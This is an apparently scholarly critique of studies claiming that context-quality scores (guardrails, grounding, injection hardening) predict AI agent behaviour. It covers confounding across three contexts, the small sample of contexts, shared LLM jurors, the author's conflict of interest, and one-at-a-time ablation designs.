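Guardrail coverage correlates with manipulation resistance at r = 0.60, so it accounts for 36% of the variance. Predicting resistance from coverage therefore gives a typical error √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 times as large as always guessing the average. That is a useful improvement, but individual evaluations would still often differ widely from the prediction. "Accounts for" describes a statistical association and doesn't mean that the guardrails caused 36% of the variance.

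### Why everything correlates along a ladder

The three contexts differ in several criteria at once, so a criterion can correlate with a behaviour that it doesn't affect. In the following invented example, hallucination resistance is 2 plus half the grounding score, manipulation resistance is 1 plus half the grounding score, and guardrails affect neither.

| Context | Grounding | Guardrails | Hallucination resistance | Manipulation resistance |
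|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Structured | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Hardened | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Guardrails have a correlation of 1 with both manipulation resistance and hallucination resistance, although they have no effect on manipulation resistance. A researcher who reported only the expected pairs, grounding with hallucination resistance and guardrails with manipulation resistance, would seem to have confirmed two separate mechanisms.

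Bousetouane reports correlations for only seven of the 36 possible pairs of six criteria and six behaviours, all of them pairs he expected to be related. He defends this by saying that he derived the pairs from plausible causes of failure before the experiment, and that all seven correlations have the expected sign. But if better contexts improve behaviour generally, the other 29 correlations would probably be positive too. To support the specific mechanisms, the expected pairs need to correlate more strongly than the others.

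The published averages for three of the behaviours (safety, hallucination resistance and tool use) allow a rough check. Across the three contexts, all seven criteria correlate with each behaviour at between 0.89 and 1.00. Tool schema quality correlates more strongly with safety (above 0.99) than injection hardening does (0.92), although injection hardening is the criterion that should predict safety. With only three points, nearly any two scores that both rise will correlate strongly, so these figures aren't comparable with the correlations across 300 evaluations. They show only that the expected pairs of criterion and behaviour don't stand out in the averages.

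*AgentLens* (2026) found a similar problem when comparing 15 coding systems. The raw correlations between its measures mostly reflected a broad "quality factor", because systems that did well on one measure tended to do well on others.

The step from structured to hardened comes closest to testing guardrails separately, because role clarity, tool descriptions and grounding hardly changed. Guardrail coverage and injection hardening each rose by 1.7 points, but safety fell by 0.15 and critical failures became slightly more frequent. The positive correlations with safety must therefore come largely from the first step, where everything improved together.

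Bousetouane interprets the decline as a trade-off in which stricter rules make an agent more cautious and less likely to finish the task. That could explain a lower score for task success or tool use, but not for safety. The changes are small and could be due to chance. The published averages omit manipulation resistance, the behaviour that correlates most strongly with guardrails, so readers can't check whether adding guardrails improved it.

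### The number of contexts

Three fields with three contexts each make nine distinct contexts, unless Bousetouane wrote several versions of each, which he doesn't mention. Repeating an evaluation with the same context gives a more precise estimate of how agents behave with it, but doesn't add another context on which to test the score.

If 300 evaluations were independent, a correlation of 0.60 would have a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.67. With nine independent cases, the interval would be −0.11 to 0.90. The second interval is only an illustration, because averaging the evaluations for each context would change the correlation. But the first would be far too narrow for drawing conclusions about contexts the study didn't include.

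The paper doesn't give the number of evaluations per condition, but it may have been nine. To two decimal places, the averages for critical failures, 4.11, 1.33 and 1.56, equal 37/9, 12/9 and 14/9. With about a hundred evaluations per condition, all three averages would match ninths less than once in a thousand times, though the match may still be a coincidence.

### The same judges on both sides

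Bousetouane keeps the context score out of the behaviour score, the final grade and the release decision, and argues that this makes the test non-circular. It does prevent the correlation that would arise automatically if the context score were part of the behaviour score. But the same juror configuration scored both the contexts and the behaviour, so the jurors' preferences could influence both sets of scores.

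The context may also affect the behaviour score directly. According to the program's documentation, which ProofAgent published before the study, the jurors who score behaviour are "calibrated against your real system prompt", documents and tool descriptions. If a developer supplies no context, the documented rules also cap the agent's score at 5 for instruction following and 8 for hallucination resistance. The study did supply contexts, so those caps may never have applied, but they show that, by design, the two assessments aren't fully separate.

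An agent's context is more likely to affect its behaviour score through refusals. The program flags vague refusals that don't cite a rule, and its jurors can mark a turn as an "unanchored" pass. Suppose two agents refuse the same improper refund in the same words, but only one has a refund policy in its context. If the jurors give less credit to the refusal without a policy behind it, the agents will get different scores for the same behaviour. Hiding the contexts from the jurors when they score the transcripts would prevent this.

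Human raters are also prone to a halo effect, in which a general impression influences their scores for separate traits. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in language models that graded essays. It adjusted for real differences between essays and found that scores for different traits still correlated at 0.264 on average. On matched traits, no model showed a stronger effect than the more affected of two human raters, so replacing the jurors with people wouldn't necessarily help.

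Using several judges doesn't solve the problem either, since they can share a bias. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid judge must change its verdict when the property it judges changes, and keep it when only something else changes. Agreement between judges doesn't show that they meet either condition.

Bousetouane's second test shows signs of this difficulty. A documentation agent wrote a policy manual from each of the three contexts, and it scored 2 for hallucination resistance with the poor context and 10 with the other two. A separate check found no unsupported claims in any of the manuals, including the one that scored 2. Bousetouane relies on the score, but the jurors may have marked that manual down for something other than invented claims, such as a lack of sources.

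The choice of juror model can affect the score as much as the context does. In the earlier paper, one customer-support agent scored 6.60 when a large model ran the test and 9.00 when a small one did. That difference of 2.40 is about the same as the gain from the poor to the structured context (2.34). In the other seven comparisons, though, the scores differed by at most 0.4.

Bousetouane also has an interest in the outcome. He is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai and is the original author of the program, whose copyright belongs to ProofAI LLC. The company supported the study. The results may still be right, but a replication by researchers outside the company would be more convincing, and the open code would help them do it.

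### Changing one criterion at a time

A better experiment would start from the structured context and worsen one criterion at a time. For example, the researchers could remove the argument types from the tool descriptions and leave everything else unchanged. If tool schema quality has the proposed effect, tool use should fall while manipulation resistance stays about the same. With seven such changes, each field would have eight contexts, including the original. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) used this approach to measure how changes to tool descriptions affected behaviour.

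Some criteria are hard to change without affecting others. A new guardrail can conflict with an existing instruction, and the hardened contexts scored 1.3 points higher on instruction consistency as well as on guardrails. The researchers would therefore have to score all seven criteria after each edit. They would also need controls for length and format, like the records with blank fields in the metadata experiment.

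Changing one criterion at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination, such as a guardrail that works only if a tool description states which actions are irreversible. Testing every combination of seven criteria, each good or bad, would take 2⁷ = 128 contexts. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used eight of the 16 possible combinations of four components, chosen so that the effect of one component couldn't be mistaken for the joint effect of two others. The same kind of design for seven criteria needs 16 contexts.

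Where possible, the outcomes should be checked directly rather than left to a judge's opinion. A log can show whether the agent called the right tool or issued a forbidden refund. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) compared quality scores for sales conversations with actual sales. In its pilot, AI agents scored higher than human agents, but humans made all three sales. The comparison therefore mixed the effect of quality with that of agent type. The researchers then analysed 60 conversations conducted only by humans.

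Finally, the researchers would fix the prediction formula before testing it on contexts not used to develop it, preferably from other authors and fields. The formula would have to predict behaviour better than a single overall rating does. If it didn't, the seven separate scores might still help a developer find faults, but they wouldn't support the claim that each criterion predicts its own kind of behaviour.

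### Context scores as evidence of readiness

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes using the context score to help decide whether an agent is ready for deployment. His ProofAgent Index combines scores from 0 to 100 for behaviour (E), context (Q), compliance with rules (C) and the organisation's control over the agent (G). With equal weights, it is

(E × Q × C × G)^(1/4).

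A low score pulls this average down more than it would an ordinary average. Serious problems, such as a critical safety failure, cap the result below the threshold for release.

He tested 12 combinations of two fields, three models and two levels of context. One set of hostile scenarios produced the scores, and a different set determined whether each agent passed. Using new scenarios improves on the first study, but both sets used the same contexts, and the same program judged both. The index ranked failing agents below passing ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

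The published scores don't show that the context score contributed to this result. All eight failing agents had lower behaviour scores than all four passing ones, so behaviour alone gives an AUROC of 1.00, not the reported 0.80. The context score alone gives about 0.84, compared with the reported 0.88. Of the two agents with an index of 80.00, one scored 96 for behaviour and passed, while the other scored 52.04 for behaviour and failed, despite scoring at least 92 on the other three parts.

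In a separate set of 10,000 turns, the whole bundle of context changes reduced the share of turns with a defect from 65.74% to 17.84%. But the benefit depended heavily on the model. With the better contexts, Llama 3.3 70B had defects in 0.54% of turns and Llama 3 8B in 52.13%, so a context score is weak evidence of readiness unless you know which model will use the context.
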